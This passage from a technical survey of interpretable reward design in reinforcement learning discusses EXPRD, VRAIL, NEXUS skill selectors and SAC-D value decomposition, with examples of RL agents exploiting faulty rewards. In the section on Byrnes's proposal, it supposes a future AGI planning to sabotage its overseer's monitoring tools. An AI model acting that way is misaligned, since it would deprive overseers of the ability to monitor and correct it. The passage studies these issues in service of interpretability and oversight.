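A potential usually produces a different number for almost every state and action, which makes it hard to read. Devidze rates potential-based rewards as safe and informative (meaning they help the agent learn quickly) but not interpretable, and hand-written rewards for subgoals as interpretable and informative but not safe. The thesis presents a method, EXPRD (explicable reward design), that aims for all three properties.

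EXPRD treats a reward function as more interpretable when fewer states carry a reward. A teacher who already knows the optimal policy sets a limit on the number of these states, not counting the goal. An algorithm adds states one at a time, choosing the one that helps most, and calculates how much each action there should earn. Under the new reward, the target policy's action must still be worth more than every action that is wrong for the original task, by at least a fixed margin. Within that constraint, the algorithm makes the right actions stand out as clearly as possible to an agent that looks only a few steps ahead.

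This guarantee is slightly weaker than a potential's. Any policy that is best under the new reward is also best for the original task, but some of the original best policies may no longer be best under the new reward. EXPRD can therefore favour one of several equally good ways of doing the task, which a potential cannot do. It still cannot produce a cautious submarine if caution lowers the score on the original task.

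Devidze tested the method on a grid of 49 squares divided into four rooms, with a reward of 10 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.95. The table gives the number of training episodes a Q-learning agent needed to reach 25% and 95% of the highest possible return, based on averages over 40 runs.

| Reward | States with a reward | Episodes to 25% | Episodes to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1 | 1,688 | 20,570 |
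| Potential based on optimal values | 49 | 3 | 15 |
| Hand-written, five subgoals | 6 | 1,010 | never |
| EXPRD, same five subgoals | 6 | 49 | 14,252 |
| EXPRD, three states of its own choice | 4 | 177 | 1,514 |
| EXPRD, five states of its own choice | 6 | 37 | 822 |

The hand-written reward gave the agent 1 for the right action at each subgoal, mostly the doorways between rooms, and −1 for any other action there. A sensible programmer might write such a reward, but the agent never learned the task with it. The invented example suggests why. An agent that steps back and forth through a doorway can collect 1 on every second step, for a total of 1 / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 10.3 after discounting, which is more than it gets for reaching the goal. EXPRD used the same five subgoals without this fault, so the problem was the reward amounts rather than the choice of states.

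Learning was slower with sparse rewards than with the full potential. With rewards at five states it chose itself, EXPRD needed about 55 times as many episodes as the full potential, though it still learned 25 times as fast as the task reward alone. Both methods also require the teacher to know the optimal policy or the optimal values in advance. That may be reasonable for an educational game, one of the uses Devidze has in mind, where the teacher can solve the puzzle and the learner is a person. The methods are much less useful for an agent that has to solve a problem nobody has solved yet.

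Counting states is also a rough measure of readability. EXPRD does not require the chosen states to have obvious names, as a doorway does, and a person still has to read a separate number for each action in each state. In a second test, where an agent on a line had to fetch a key before going to the goal, EXPRD gave a high reward for picking up the key, which a person would probably call a skill. Devidze did not test whether these rewards help people predict or correct an agent's behaviour.

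A later method in the thesis, EXPADARD, adjusts the reward while the agent learns. A reward counts as interpretable here if it fits a structure chosen in advance. In the room task, for example, the reward had to treat all nine squares in a block alike. The adjustments sped up learning, especially when the learners started with different bad policies. But the final policy then results from a series of reward functions, so an inspector who reads only the latest one sees only part of what shaped it.

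### VRAIL and the taxi

Kim, Jang and Han (2025), in *VRAIL*, kept the potential and made that readable instead. They used the game Taxi, in which an agent drives around a small grid, picks up a passenger and delivers them to a destination. A DQN agent trains for 100 rounds. A much simpler model then learns to approximate the agent's value estimates from 19 yes-or-no features, such as whether the taxi is in a certain row or whether the passenger is aboard. In the linear version, the estimate is a weighted sum:

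Φ(s) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₉x₁₉

This estimate becomes the potential for the next 100 rounds, and the cycle repeats 20 times. A second, quadratic version gives a weight to each pair of features. "Interpretable" here means each weight belongs to a named feature or pair of features, so a person can see which ones the model weights most heavily.

In the linear version, having the passenger in the taxi had the largest average weight over ten runs. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that the method discovered picking up the passenger as a subgoal. The weight is easy to understand, but the linear model leaves out much of what a driver needs to know. It adds one number for the taxi's position to another for the passenger's, so it cannot represent the distance between them. The quadratic version can, but it needs a 19 by 19 table of weights.

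The gains in learning were modest. Ordinary DQN learned the task in 8 of 10 runs, linear VRAIL in all 10 and quadratic VRAIL in 9, but these differences could be due to chance. To compare speed, the researchers excluded the two fastest and two slowest runs of each method. In the remaining runs, DQN took about 718 rounds to reach an average reward of 5, linear VRAIL 736 and quadratic VRAIL 660.

The original theorem may also not fully cover VRAIL, because the potential changes during training. Bahrpeyma explains that the guarantee can still hold when the potential changes, but only if the bonuses use the old and new potentials consistently. A learned potential will not be zero in final states unless the programmer sets it to zero there, and Kim and colleagues do not mention this step.

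They also tried adding a learned bonus directly, without the potential-based form. It worked in some runs and was unstable in others, which they suggest was probably because it changed the agent's ultimate objective. With the potential-based form, the weights describe the agent's progress without giving it a lasting preference for the features they name. The taxi gains potential when the passenger gets in and loses it by the end of the trip. Raising that weight might help an agent learn to pick up passengers sooner, but it would not increase a fully trained taxi's preference for picking them up.

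## Training each skill separately and choosing between them by rule

A designer can avoid weighing skill rewards against the task reward by never adding them together. In a two-level agent, each skill has its own policy, trained only on that skill's reward, and a selector decides which skill acts at any moment. The agent has separate value estimates for rescuing divers and for surfacing. Multiplying the surface reward by ten would multiply the surfacing estimates by ten, but would not change the best action for surfacing or affect the other skills.

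Researchers usually describe such agents with the options framework (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999). An option is a policy together with the states in which it can start and a rule for when it ends. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual cycle, in which the selector picks an option, the agent follows it until it ends, and the selector picks again. In that paper's agent, the selector trains on the task reward, and for each choice it receives the sum of the task rewards that arrive while the chosen option is running.

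Training skills separately does not fix a faulty skill reward. If the surfacing reward rewards the submarine for every upward step, the surfacing skill will still learn to bob up and down. A selector trained on the task reward can at least learn that this skill earns no task reward and choose another, but a selector with fixed rules will keep the submarine bobbing for as long as the surfacing rule applies.

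### Two forerunners

*Learning by Playing* (2018), by Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues, introduced a method of this kind called Scheduled Auxiliary Control. The researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack one block on another, and they rewarded only a finished stack. An arm that moves at random almost never builds one, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. The researchers added 13 simple rewards, such as for touching something, moving a block or getting one block above the other, and trained a policy and a value function for each. Every policy learned from the movements recorded under all the policies.

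A scheduler chose which policy would control the arm for the next nine seconds. It kept a table of the average stacking reward that had followed each sequence of choices in the last 50 attempts, and it favoured the choices with the highest averages, regardless of the scene in front of the arm.

An ordinary agent trained only on the stacking reward never learned the task, while the scheduled agent learned it in every run, even when the scheduler chose at random. On a harder task, putting two blocks into a box with a lid, only the learned scheduler succeeded. A real robot arm, with simpler controls, learned to lift a block in about ten hours and then succeeded in all of roughly 50 trials.

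Riedmiller and colleagues wanted better exploration, not a more readable agent. Stacking had its own policy, and by the end of training the scheduler's highest estimate was for choosing that policy twice in a row. The named skills had helped the arm find the reward, but they no longer explained how it stacked blocks.

In *Hierarchical and Interpretable Skill Acquisition in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained an agent to handle coloured blocks in a Minecraft room. Each skill had a two-word instruction, such as "Get blue". Four verbs (find, get, put and stack) and six colours made 24 tasks, which the agent learned in stages, in an order chosen by people. At each step, a switch either called a skill from an earlier stage by its instruction or let the agent act directly. To carry out "Get blue", for example, the agent could issue "Find blue" and then pick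 up the block. It received a reward of 1 for completing the task and −0.5 for giving an impossible instruction, such as one to find a block that wasn't there.

Reusing skills helped the agent handle new situations. The researchers trained it to fetch a block that was alone in the room, then tested it with other blocks present. It fetched the right one 94% of the time, compared with 29% for a single-level agent. Their evidence for interpretability was weaker, consisting of example plans. An observer can read the instruction but can't see why the agent chose it, because the switch and the part that chooses the instruction are both neural networks.

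Saulières lists two-level agents among those with interpretable policies, but in many of them the choice between skills is hard to interpret. Henaff and colleagues trained one on 30 billion steps of NetHack with a separate reward for each skill, and it clearly outperformed single-level agents. An observer could see what the agent was doing from a log of its skills, but not why it chose each one, because the selector is a neural network.

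### How NEXUS works

NEXUS, the agent for which Emunds and colleagues wrote the three Seaquest rewards, can use a selector that people can read. At every time step, the selector receives a list of the objects on the screen and facts such as the oxygen level, then picks a skill. That skill's network then chooses the action. NEXUS can therefore change skill at every step, whereas SCALAR, the system by Zabounidis and colleagues, carries out its skills in a planned order.

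Every skill learns from every step, even when another skill is acting. Suppose the fighting skill moves the submarine left to line up a shot and happens to pick up a diver. The program calculates all three skill rewards for that step: 0 for fighting, 1 for rescuing and 0 for surfacing. The rescue network then raises its estimate of the value of moving left in that situation. Q-learning allows this because its update uses the value of the best next action, whether or not the agent takes it.

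NEXUS blends that value with the rewards that actually followed. For skill n, each estimate moves towards this target:

target(t) = rₙ(t) + γ [λ × target(t+1) + (1 − λ) × max Qₙ(s(t+1), a′)]

With λ at 0, this is the ordinary Q-learning target. On the Atari games, NEXUS sets λ to 0.5 or 0.65 for its skills, so a reward affects the estimates for earlier steps sooner. The drawback is that each skill's estimates partly reflect what the other skills did next. This effect fades quickly, and even with λ at 0.65, a reward ten steps later enters the target directly at only about 1% of its size.

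Emunds and colleagues compared three selectors:

- The neural selector is a network that estimates the future game score for each choice of skill and takes the highest.
- The symbolic selector is a short list of fixed rules.
- The mixed selector, which the researchers call neuro-symbolic, uses rules to decide which skills are allowed and a network to choose among them.

An agent with the symbolic selector never trains directly on the task reward, and the score affects its training only through the fight reward. Unlike potential-based shaping, this design does not guarantee that the task's best policy is preserved. Designers can also give the selector its own reward, as *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) does with rewards based on a person's specifications.

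GPT-4o drafted the skills, their rewards and the symbolic selector for Seaquest and Kangaroo. The researchers kept most of the structure but changed the meaning of five of the six skill rewards. In Seaquest, they dropped a skill for avoiding obstacles and moved its penalty for dying into the fight reward. GPT-4o's draft also calculated the number of divers aboard by subtracting the visible divers from six, so it would have treated the submarine as full whenever no divers were visible. For Crafter, a survival game much like Craftax, the researchers wrote all the skill rewards by hand. They also derived the mixed selector's rules by hand for every game.

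*Skill-Latent Rewards* (2026) describes how to automate the choice of skills. A language model proposes several sets of skills, an agent trains with each set, and the method keeps the set that gives the highest average return. This saves work, but it may favour skills that score well over skills that people would recognise.

### Tracing one decision

The symbolic selector for Seaquest amounts to four rules, which the program checks in order:

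1. If oxygen is low or all six divers are aboard, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue.
4. Otherwise, fight.

Oxygen counts as low below 10 units, and an enemy counts as close within 40 pixels. Suppose the submarine has 30 units of oxygen and two divers aboard, with a shark 25 pixels away and a third diver in view. Oxygen is not low and the submarine is not full, so the first rule does not apply. The shark is close, so the second rule selects fighting. The fighting network then compares its 18 estimates and might select firing to the right. If the shot destroys the shark and no other enemy is close, the third rule selects rescuing at the next step.

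Someone who knows the game can find a fault in these rules without running the agent. The first rule sends the submarine up when oxygen is low even if it has no divers aboard, and surfacing without a diver loses a life. Staying down would lose a life too, so the rules need to act earlier, for example by sending an empty submarine to pick up a diver while it still has 20 units of oxygen.

The mixed selector always allows fighting. It allows rescuing when a diver is available, and surfacing when oxygen is low or the submarine is full. If several skills are allowed, the network's estimates decide. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Policy Guidance* (2025), presented an earlier version of the agent, called LENS, and printed these estimates for three situations:

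| Situation | Fight | Rescue | Surface | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy close, diver near it | 156.10 | 151.42 | not allowed | Fight |
| Diver easier to reach | 273.32 | 277.47 | not allowed | Rescue |
| Six divers aboard, enemy close | 395.02 | not allowed | 405.52 | Surface |

The top two estimates differ by at most about 3% in each case. The rules explain why surfacing was impossible in the first situation, but not why the agent chose fighting over rescuing. Emunds and colleagues suggest that it fought because the diver was near the enemy, but this is an interpretation of the screen, not an output of the selector.

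### Scores, skills and the goals in the manual

Emunds and colleagues trained each agent six times, with different random seeds, on Seaquest, Kangaroo and Crafter. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs from platform to platform to reach her baby. She can also earn points by punching monkeys and collecting fruit, and ordinary agents often keep punching monkeys instead of climbing to the baby.

The NEXUS agents learned a broader range of skills than the single-level agents. In Seaquest they learned to rescue divers and surface as well as shoot, and in Kangaroo to climb and collect fruit. In Crafter they learned all five listed skills, while an ordinary PQN agent learned only some. The researchers measured learning with the skill rewards, which the single-level agents had never received.

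The trained agents were also tested on easier versions of the games, such as Seaquest without enemies. The table shows average scores and numbers of divers collected, including those for two earlier systems: NUDGE, which uses logic rules, and BlendRL, which combines such rules with a neural policy.

| Agent | Score | Divers | Score without enemies | Divers without enemies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 | 6.7 | 0 | 4.7 |
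| PQN | 1,361 | 4.8 | 0 | 4.0 |
| NEXUS, neural selector | 2,101 | 9.2 | 0 | 6.7 |
| NEXUS, symbolic selector | 2,229 | 12.4 | 9,417 | 41.0 |
| NEXUS, mixed selector | 2,186 | 10.8 | 2,483 | 15.3 |
| NUDGE | 47 | 4.1 | 113 | 7.3 |
| BlendRL | 2,139 | 15.8 | 24,756 | 55.6 |

In the ordinary game, all three NEXUS agents outscored PPO and PQN and collected more divers. However, the C51 agent that Blüml and colleagues tested scored more than 50 times as much as the NEXUS agents, so these results do not show that a readable selector can match the best neural agents.

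The researchers see the extra divers as evidence that NEXUS is less prone to reward hacking, since the manual gives rescuing divers as the goal. But they trained the rescue skill on the same count of divers that they used to measure success. Similarly, in Kangaroo, the climbing skill earns reward for moving up, and the test measures how far up the kangaroo gets. The results therefore show that the agents learned what the extra rewards taught them, using information that PPO and PQN never had.

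The results for Kangaroo were less consistent. The simplified game removes all threats, and level completion measures how far the kangaroo climbed. A value above 100% presumably means the agent went on to the next level.

| Agent | Score | Level completion | Score without threats | Level completion without threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 550 | 33.3% | 150 | 33.3% |
| PQN | 950 | 47.3% | 339 | 40.5% |
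| NEXUS, neural selector | 1,889 | 70.6% | 551 | 58.9% |
| NEXUS, symbolic selector | 1,030 | 83.8% | 449 | 52.0% |
| NEXUS, mixed selector | 909 | 85.6% | 675 | 72.1% |
| NUDGE | 1,522 | 110.0% | 1,967 | 101.7% |
| BlendRL | 1,956 | 101.7% | 1,944 | 118.3% |

Of the three NEXUS versions, the one with the neural selector scored highest in the ordinary game but climbed the least, although its results varied widely between runs. NUDGE and BlendRL climbed further than any NEXUS agent. Emunds and colleagues attribute much of those two systems' success in the simplified games to detailed rules that took people a lot of work to write.

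The researchers also tested NEXUS on Pong, Breakout and Freeway, where it performed about as well as ordinary agents. These games are a weaker test of the idea because they hardly need separate skills. In Freeway, for example, "move up" is little more than a single joystick action.

### Separating the skill rewards from the rules

Unlike an ordinary agent, NEXUS has skill rewards, separate networks and, in two versions, rules that contain advice about the game. Finding out which of these differences matters requires comparing agents that differ in only one of them.

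The effect of the skill rewards is best judged by comparing HPQN, a two-level agent with a neural selector and no skill rewards, with the neural version of NEXUS, which adds the rewards but has no rules. Emunds and colleagues plot HPQN's results but do not give the numbers. They report that NEXUS beat the baseline agents, as a group, on both score and divers in Seaquest and got further in Kangaroo. This suggests that the skill rewards help even without readable rules, but does not show how much.

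In ordinary Seaquest, replacing the neural selector with the symbolic one barely changed the score but raised the number of divers from 9.2 to 12.4. The number of divers also varied less between runs, with the standard deviation falling from 4.2 to 0.7.

The rules made much more difference in Seaquest without enemies, where the score rose from zero to 9,417. When no enemy is close, the third rule sends the submarine after divers, and once six are aboard, the first rule sends it to the surface. The neural selector had no such rules and was trained only with enemies present. The mixed selector scored lower than the symbolic one, possibly because it always allows fighting, even when there are no enemies.

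When threats are removed from Kangaroo, level completion is a fairer measure of robustness than score, because removing the monkeys also removes a way to earn points. Level completion fell by 12 percentage points with the neural selector, 14 with the mixed selector and 32 with the symbolic selector. The neural selector looks less robust than the symbolic one when judged by score, which fell by 71% and 56% respectively. The mixed selector climbed the furthest of the three in the simplified game.

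Emunds and colleagues attribute the robustness of NEXUS to rules that switch off unnecessary skills. This explanation fits the Seaquest results well. But when they removed the need to drink in Crafter, all three versions, including the neural one, did at least as well as before, which the rules cannot explain.

In a further experiment, reported in an appendix, the researchers removed the two-level structure and trained three single PQN agents on the skill rewards. One agent received an equally weighted sum of the rewards, and another received a sum with weights from a language model. The third received at each step only the reward for the skill that the symbolic rules would have selected.

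All three fell far short of NEXUS in both Seaquest and Kangaroo. They learned individual behaviours, such as rescuing divers or surfacing, but did not combine them to play well. The agent with switched rewards had the same rules and skill rewards as symbolic NEXUS, so its failure suggests that separate policies and value functions matter too.

One possible reason is that a single value function counts the rewards of every skill. Suppose the submarine has five divers aboard. When it picks up a sixth, the rules select surfacing, and the agent earns nothing for shooting or rescuing until the submarine has surfaced. A single network may therefore learn to avoid the sixth diver. In NEXUS, the rescue network is not trained on the fight reward, so losing that reward does not teach it to avoid the diver.

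The experiment is less decisive about the simple sums. It gives designers a reason to be careful when adding up skill rewards, but it doesn't prove that every weighted sum will fail. The researchers describe the sums as combinations of skill rewards and don't mention the game score, so these agents may have lacked the task reward that the usual formula includes. Equal weights also left the skill rewards far from balanced, since a single hit earned 1 and a refilled tank earned 0.1. A designer who tuned the weights might have done better.

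The researchers also tested whether the mixed selector's network contributed anything beyond its rules. They replaced the network with a random choice among the allowed skills and held each choice for at least 20 steps. Performance dropped noticeably in both games, and more in Seaquest, so the rules alone were not enough when they allowed several skills at once.

### How readable the selector is

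Emunds and colleagues measured readability without human subjects by counting the rules and their conditions and calculating the average number of checks needed to reach a decision. They compared NEXUS with NUDGE, the system introduced in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*. NUDGE uses a trained neural agent to guide its search for logic rules, which choose individual actions. One rule, for example, makes the submarine fire left if it is facing left and a visible enemy is on that side at the same depth.

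| Seaquest policy | Rules | Conditions (predicates) | Average checks per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS, symbolic selector | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| NEXUS, mixed selector | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

For symbolic NEXUS, the average comes from four possible routes through the rules. Surfacing takes one check if oxygen is low, fighting a nearby enemy takes three, and the other two outcomes take four each:

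(1 + 3 + 4 + 4) / 4 = 3

This calculation gives all four routes equal weight, regardless of how often each occurs in the game. The NUDGE figure also gives its 16 rules equal weight, and it assumes that a reader checks them from top to bottom.

The shorter rules also decide less. NUDGE's rules select a joystick action, while those of NEXUS select a skill, such as "fight", and leave a neural network to choose the joystick actions. NEXUS gives a much shorter account of what the agent is trying to do, but NUDGE gives a fuller account to a reader who wants to know how it acts.

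The figures are most misleading for the mixed selector, which needs the fewest checks but leaves many choices to a network. In Seaquest, it chose rescuing in about 20% of all steps and in 30% of the steps where rescuing was allowed, so rescuing was allowed in roughly two-thirds of all steps. Fighting is always allowed, so the network had to choose between skills in those steps, and the rules alone determined the skill in at most a third of all steps. Emunds and colleagues call the choice among allowed skills only partially interpretable and recommend the symbolic selector where readability matters most.

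The counts show only that someone could work through the symbolic rules quickly. Finding out whether the rules help people predict the agents' behaviour would require asking people to make such predictions.

### What the design depends on

In the main experiments, the agents received accurate object data directly from the game. An agent that works from camera images would sometimes miss objects or misplace them. To imitate this, the researchers made 10% of detections fail, leaving the object at its previous position, and added random errors with a standard deviation of 3 pixels.

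When the errors appeared only after training, every agent did much worse in Seaquest, although the versions with rules still rescued a fairly large number of divers. The NEXUS versions lost little when they trained with the same errors. In Kangaroo, noise during testing improved performance, and agents that also trained with noise lost little or even improved. The researchers suspect that noise in training encouraged exploration and kept the agents from relying on accidental patterns.

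The method also needs a written description of the task and someone who can correct the generated code, although Emunds and colleagues suggest that SCALAR's way of revising skills could automate part of that work. The current version works only with a fixed list of actions, such as the 18 in Seaquest, and would need a different training method to control the continuous movements of a robot arm.

Each skill is still a neural network that no one can read. Suppose the submarine runs into a shark on its way up for air. The log would show that the first rule selected surfacing because oxygen was low, and that the second rule, which deals with nearby enemies, was never applied. It would not show why the surfacing network failed to dodge. The reward functions suggest a possible reason, since the penalty for losing a life is in the fight reward and not in the surface reward.

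## Inspecting and debugging an agent through its reward components

In a two-level agent with a rule-based selector, the designer can see which skill the agent chose and which rule applied. The designer can see neither in a single policy trained on a sum of rewards, because the training method receives only the total. The designer can change this by using value decomposition, in which the training method receives each reward component separately, learns a value for each, and adds the values only when it compares actions.

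### Byrnes's proposal

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued for such a design in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*. He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future system with abilities as broad as a person's, which he expected to choose among thoughts and plans partly by how much reward it predicted for each.

Suppose an overseer discovers that the system is thinking about its own thinking. This could be part of a plan to sabotage the overseer's monitoring tools, or a harmless attempt to reason more efficiently. An ordinary value function would assign the thought a high value in both cases. Byrnes wanted to see where that value came from. If the system received one reward for following yesterday's command and another for following last week's, the overseer could check which reward made a plan attractive, even if the plan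 led to it only indirectly.

Such a breakdown would narrow the overseer's question but not always answer it. For example, a plan to disable the monitoring tools might have a high value for "following yesterday's command" if the tools were slowing that work down.

The system would still choose by the total, so its behaviour would stay the same. Byrnes estimated the extra computation at a few percent, even with 20 components, because the additional outputs would be a tiny part of a large network. He thought separate components might make the rewards easier to predict. He also expected an overseer to be able to redirect the system immediately by dropping a component.

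Byrnes presented the idea as brainstorming and had found no close precedent in a quick search, but readers supplied several in the comments. Horde, a design from 2011, learns many value functions side by side, and successor features, from 2017, let a program recalculate an agent's values when the reward changes. One commenter pointed to OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2. Its network had extra outputs, called prediction heads, used mostly for interpretation and diagnosis. In August 2021 Byrnes added that he had come to think the idea was practical because of this literature and his own theory that the brain does much the same thing.

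### Why the values add up

Value decomposition works because values add up whenever rewards do. Suppose the reward at each step is a weighted sum of components:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

For any fixed policy, the value of an action is then the same weighted sum of the component values:

Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + … + wₙQₙ(s, a)

Here Qᵢ is the average discounted total of component i that the agent will collect after taking action a. The proof has two steps. First, discounting multiplies every component at a given time step by the same factor, so the discounted total splits into one total per component. Second, the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even if the components tend to rise and fall together. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) give the full proof in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* and point out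 that each component can be a complicated function of the situation, as long as the components are added together.

All the component values must describe the same policy. Suppose a submarine has time either to pick up a diver, worth 4, or to refill its tank, worth 6. If the diver value is calculated as if the agent goes for the diver, and the oxygen value as if it goes up for air, they add up to 10, which no policy can earn. MacGlashan and colleagues find this fault in an earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture, which can fail to reach the best overall policy because each of its value functions is optimal only for its own component. The same is true of the skill networks in NEXUS. Each estimates mainly what its own skill could collect, so adding the fighting, rescuing and surfacing estimates would not give the value of what the submarine actually does.

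### Reading one choice

Suppose a Seaquest agent with three reward components has to choose between surfacing and chasing a diver. These are invented values:

| Option | Oxygen | Divers | Fighting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Chase a diver | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Difference | +5 | −3 | −1 | +1 |

The agent surfaces because surfacing totals 8 and chasing the diver totals 7. From these totals alone, an engineer could tell that the decision was close, but not why. Without the oxygen column, surfacing totals 2 and chasing the diver 6, so the agent would chase the diver instead. Without the fighting column, the totals are 7 and 5, and the agent would still surface. Oxygen therefore has a large influence on this choice, while fighting slightly favors chasing the diver.

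The bottom row of the table is a reward difference explanation, one of two formats that Saulières lists for this kind of data. The other, the minimal sufficient explanation, gives the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. In the example, that set contains only oxygen, because its advantage of 5 exceeds the combined disadvantage of 4.

The differences between the options matter more than the size of the values. If the diver value were 20 points higher for both options, it would be the largest in each row but would affect the choice no more than before.

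Crossing out a column also differs from training an agent without that reward. All the values assume that the agent will keep following its present policy, which surfaces for air. Part of the 4 points for chasing the diver may come from divers that the agent can deliver only because it refills its tank later. The calculation explains the present choice, but an agent retrained without the oxygen reward might value divers and fighting quite differently.

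### How SAC-D works

Seaquest has 18 actions, so a program can list the component values of each. A robot's action might instead be a set of motor forces with infinitely many possible settings. MacGlashan and colleagues, who worked mainly at Sony AI, adapted value decomposition to this case.

They started from soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard training method that uses two kinds of network. The critic estimates the value of actions, and the actor, which is the policy, learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. SAC also gives the agent a bonus for varying its actions, so that it doesn't settle on one behaviour too early. The new version, SAC-D, changes the critic so that it has one output per reward component, plus one for the variation bonus. Each output moves towards its own target:

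targetᵢ = rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′)

The next action, a′, comes from the current policy and is the same for every component. All the values therefore describe the same policy and can be added together. The actor then trains on their weighted sum, just as it would on a single value.

The next change is to a safeguard in SAC. The actor tends to favor actions that the critic has overrated, so SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. A naive version of SAC-D takes the lower estimate separately for each component. Suppose one critic estimates 10 for landing a spacecraft and −4 for crashing, a total of 6, and the other estimates 7 and −2, a total of 5. The naive version combines 7 with −4 and gets 3, which is lower than either critic's total. SAC-D instead uses a shared minimum, taking all the component values from the critic with the lower total, which gives 7 − 2 = 5.

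The outputs also share most of the critic's internal connections, so a change that improves one prediction can make another worse, and a component with very large errors can dominate training. A further version, SAC-D-CAGrad, addresses this with conflict-averse gradient descent, which adjusts the critic at each step to help the component that would otherwise improve least. In practice, this gave less weight to components with large errors.

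MacGlashan and colleagues also needed a way to measure influence, since there is no list of actions to compare. Ideally, they would compare the best policy with the best policy for a reward that lacks one component, but that would mean training another agent for each component. They use a small step instead:

influence of component i = λ × ‖∇Q − ∇Q₋ᵢ‖

The symbol ∇Q stands for the direction and rate at which the total value rises fastest as the action changes. Q₋ᵢ is the total without component i, and λ is a fixed step size. Since the two totals differ only by component i, the formula measures how steeply that component's value changes with the action. A component that adds 20 points whatever the agent does has an influence of zero. To compare components, the researchers usually divide each influence by the sum of all the influences.

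The shares need careful reading because they do not show whether a component pushes for or against the action. Also, if an action is already the best one and lies within the limits of the controls, the components' pushes cancel out, so an agent with only two components would show a share of 50% for each, even if removing one would change its behaviour far more than removing the other.

An engineer can still use the shares to find interesting moments. In one test, a simulated two-legged robot had to cross an obstacle course, and the forward-progress reward had the largest influence for most of the run. The penalty for falling overtook it twice, first when the robot was about to fall into a pit and again when it got stuck. The researchers thought the stuck robot preferred standing to falling, and suggested that it might need more exploration if the obstacle was passable.

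### Effects on performance and speed

Learning several values is harder than learning one, so the researchers checked whether decomposition made agents perform worse. They trained agents in eight simulated environments, including a spacecraft lander and several walking robots, with ten runs of each method. The environments already calculated their rewards as sums, so the researchers passed the separate terms to the critic. Most of these terms are costs and guiding rewards, such as fuel use or keeping the lander upright, rather than skills lasting several steps.

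Across all eight environments, the naive version performed significantly worse than ordinary SAC. SAC-D with conflict-averse gradients did slightly better than SAC, though its scores varied more. It did clearly better on the obstacle course, but MacGlashan and colleagues do not say when other designers should expect such a gain.

In Ant, which simulates a four-legged robot, SAC-D did much worse than SAC unless it used conflict-averse gradients. The researchers traced the problem to episodes that ended early, which were so rare that the critic made large errors in predicting them. In ordinary SAC, an error in the predicted forward progress can partly cancel an error in the predicted control cost. SAC-D has a separate output for each component, so each error has its full effect on training. Removing early endings from the environment made the gap between SAC and SAC-D much smaller.

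On the obstacle course, SAC completed 174 training steps per second, SAC-D completed 142, and the version with conflict-averse gradients completed 26. Separate outputs with a shared minimum therefore reduced speed by 18%, and the conflict-averse version, which performed best, ran at less than a sixth of SAC's speed. Byrnes's estimate of a few percent was too low for these agents, but most of the slowdown came from calculating the conflict-averse step, which the researchers think could be made faster.

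### Three debugging demonstrations

MacGlashan and colleagues then used the component values to look for faults. In the first demonstration, they took an agent that had learned to land a spacecraft and compared its predictions for each component with the rewards that followed. Most predictions matched well, but the one for the landing reward stayed flat after touchdown, although it should have risen as the reward came closer.

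The cause was the simulator's delay of many steps between touchdown and the landing reward. During that time the agent's observations do not change, so no network could predict from them how much of the delay remained. The researchers added an observation that counts the time since the craft stopped moving. They trained new value networks on 2,000 recorded episodes and tested them on 200 successful landings. Over the last 25 steps of each landing, the typical prediction error fell from 5.61 to 1.05. The landing component showed which reward to investigate, although a total value could also have shown a mismatch near the end of the episode.

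The second demonstration began with an impossible prediction. The crash component can only be zero or negative, yet once the agent had learned to land, its estimate sometimes rose above zero. The researchers capped the training target at zero and penalised positive estimates:

target(crash) = min(0, r(crash) + γQ(crash))

This made the predictions easier to interpret but did not improve the agent's landings. The fault was most visible when the researchers cut the agent's store of past experience from 1,000,000 steps to 20,000.

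The third fault was that the two-legged robot often stood still early in training on the obstacle course. The penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the predicted forward reward was close to zero. A robot with little training falls much more often than it walks, so it learns about the penalty first and may stop trying to move. The researchers reduced the weight of the falling penalty to 0.01, then raised it gradually to about 1 over a million training steps. Robots trained this way made significantly more forward progress during the first 200,000 steps.

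Here the researchers inferred a possible cause from the component values and tested it by changing one weight. Someone watching the robot could have seen that it stood still, but might have blamed its motors, its observations or the size of its network. Even so, SAC-D eventually learned good policies in both environments without these repairs. The people who looked for the faults had also invented the tools, and nobody tried to find the same faults from the score alone, so we can't tell from these demonstrations how much time the tools would save an ordinary engineer.

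A component value is the agent's estimate, and it can be wrong. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that people who treat these estimates as facts may draw false conclusions. The total can be right even when the components are wrong. If the Seaquest agent estimated 4 for oxygen and 3 for divers when the true values of surfacing were 6 and 1, the total would be the same and the agent would still surface. But anyone reading the components would underestimate how much oxygen contributed to that choice.

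Engineers can test the estimates by comparing them with the rewards that follow, as in the landing example. This is harder for an action the agent rejected. To find out whether chasing the diver was worth 7, they would have to repeatedly return the game to the same moment, force the agent to start the chase, and let it continue.

### Whether people understand the agent better

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports an early test with 124 people who had not studied computer science or taken a course in AI. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack something in one of four areas of a map. One group saw only the game and the score. Another also saw reward bars, which showed, for each possible attack, the agent's estimates of six kinds of future reward, such as those for damage to enemy forts or friendly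 towns. A third saw heat maps of what had affected the estimates, and a fourth saw both the bars and the heat maps.

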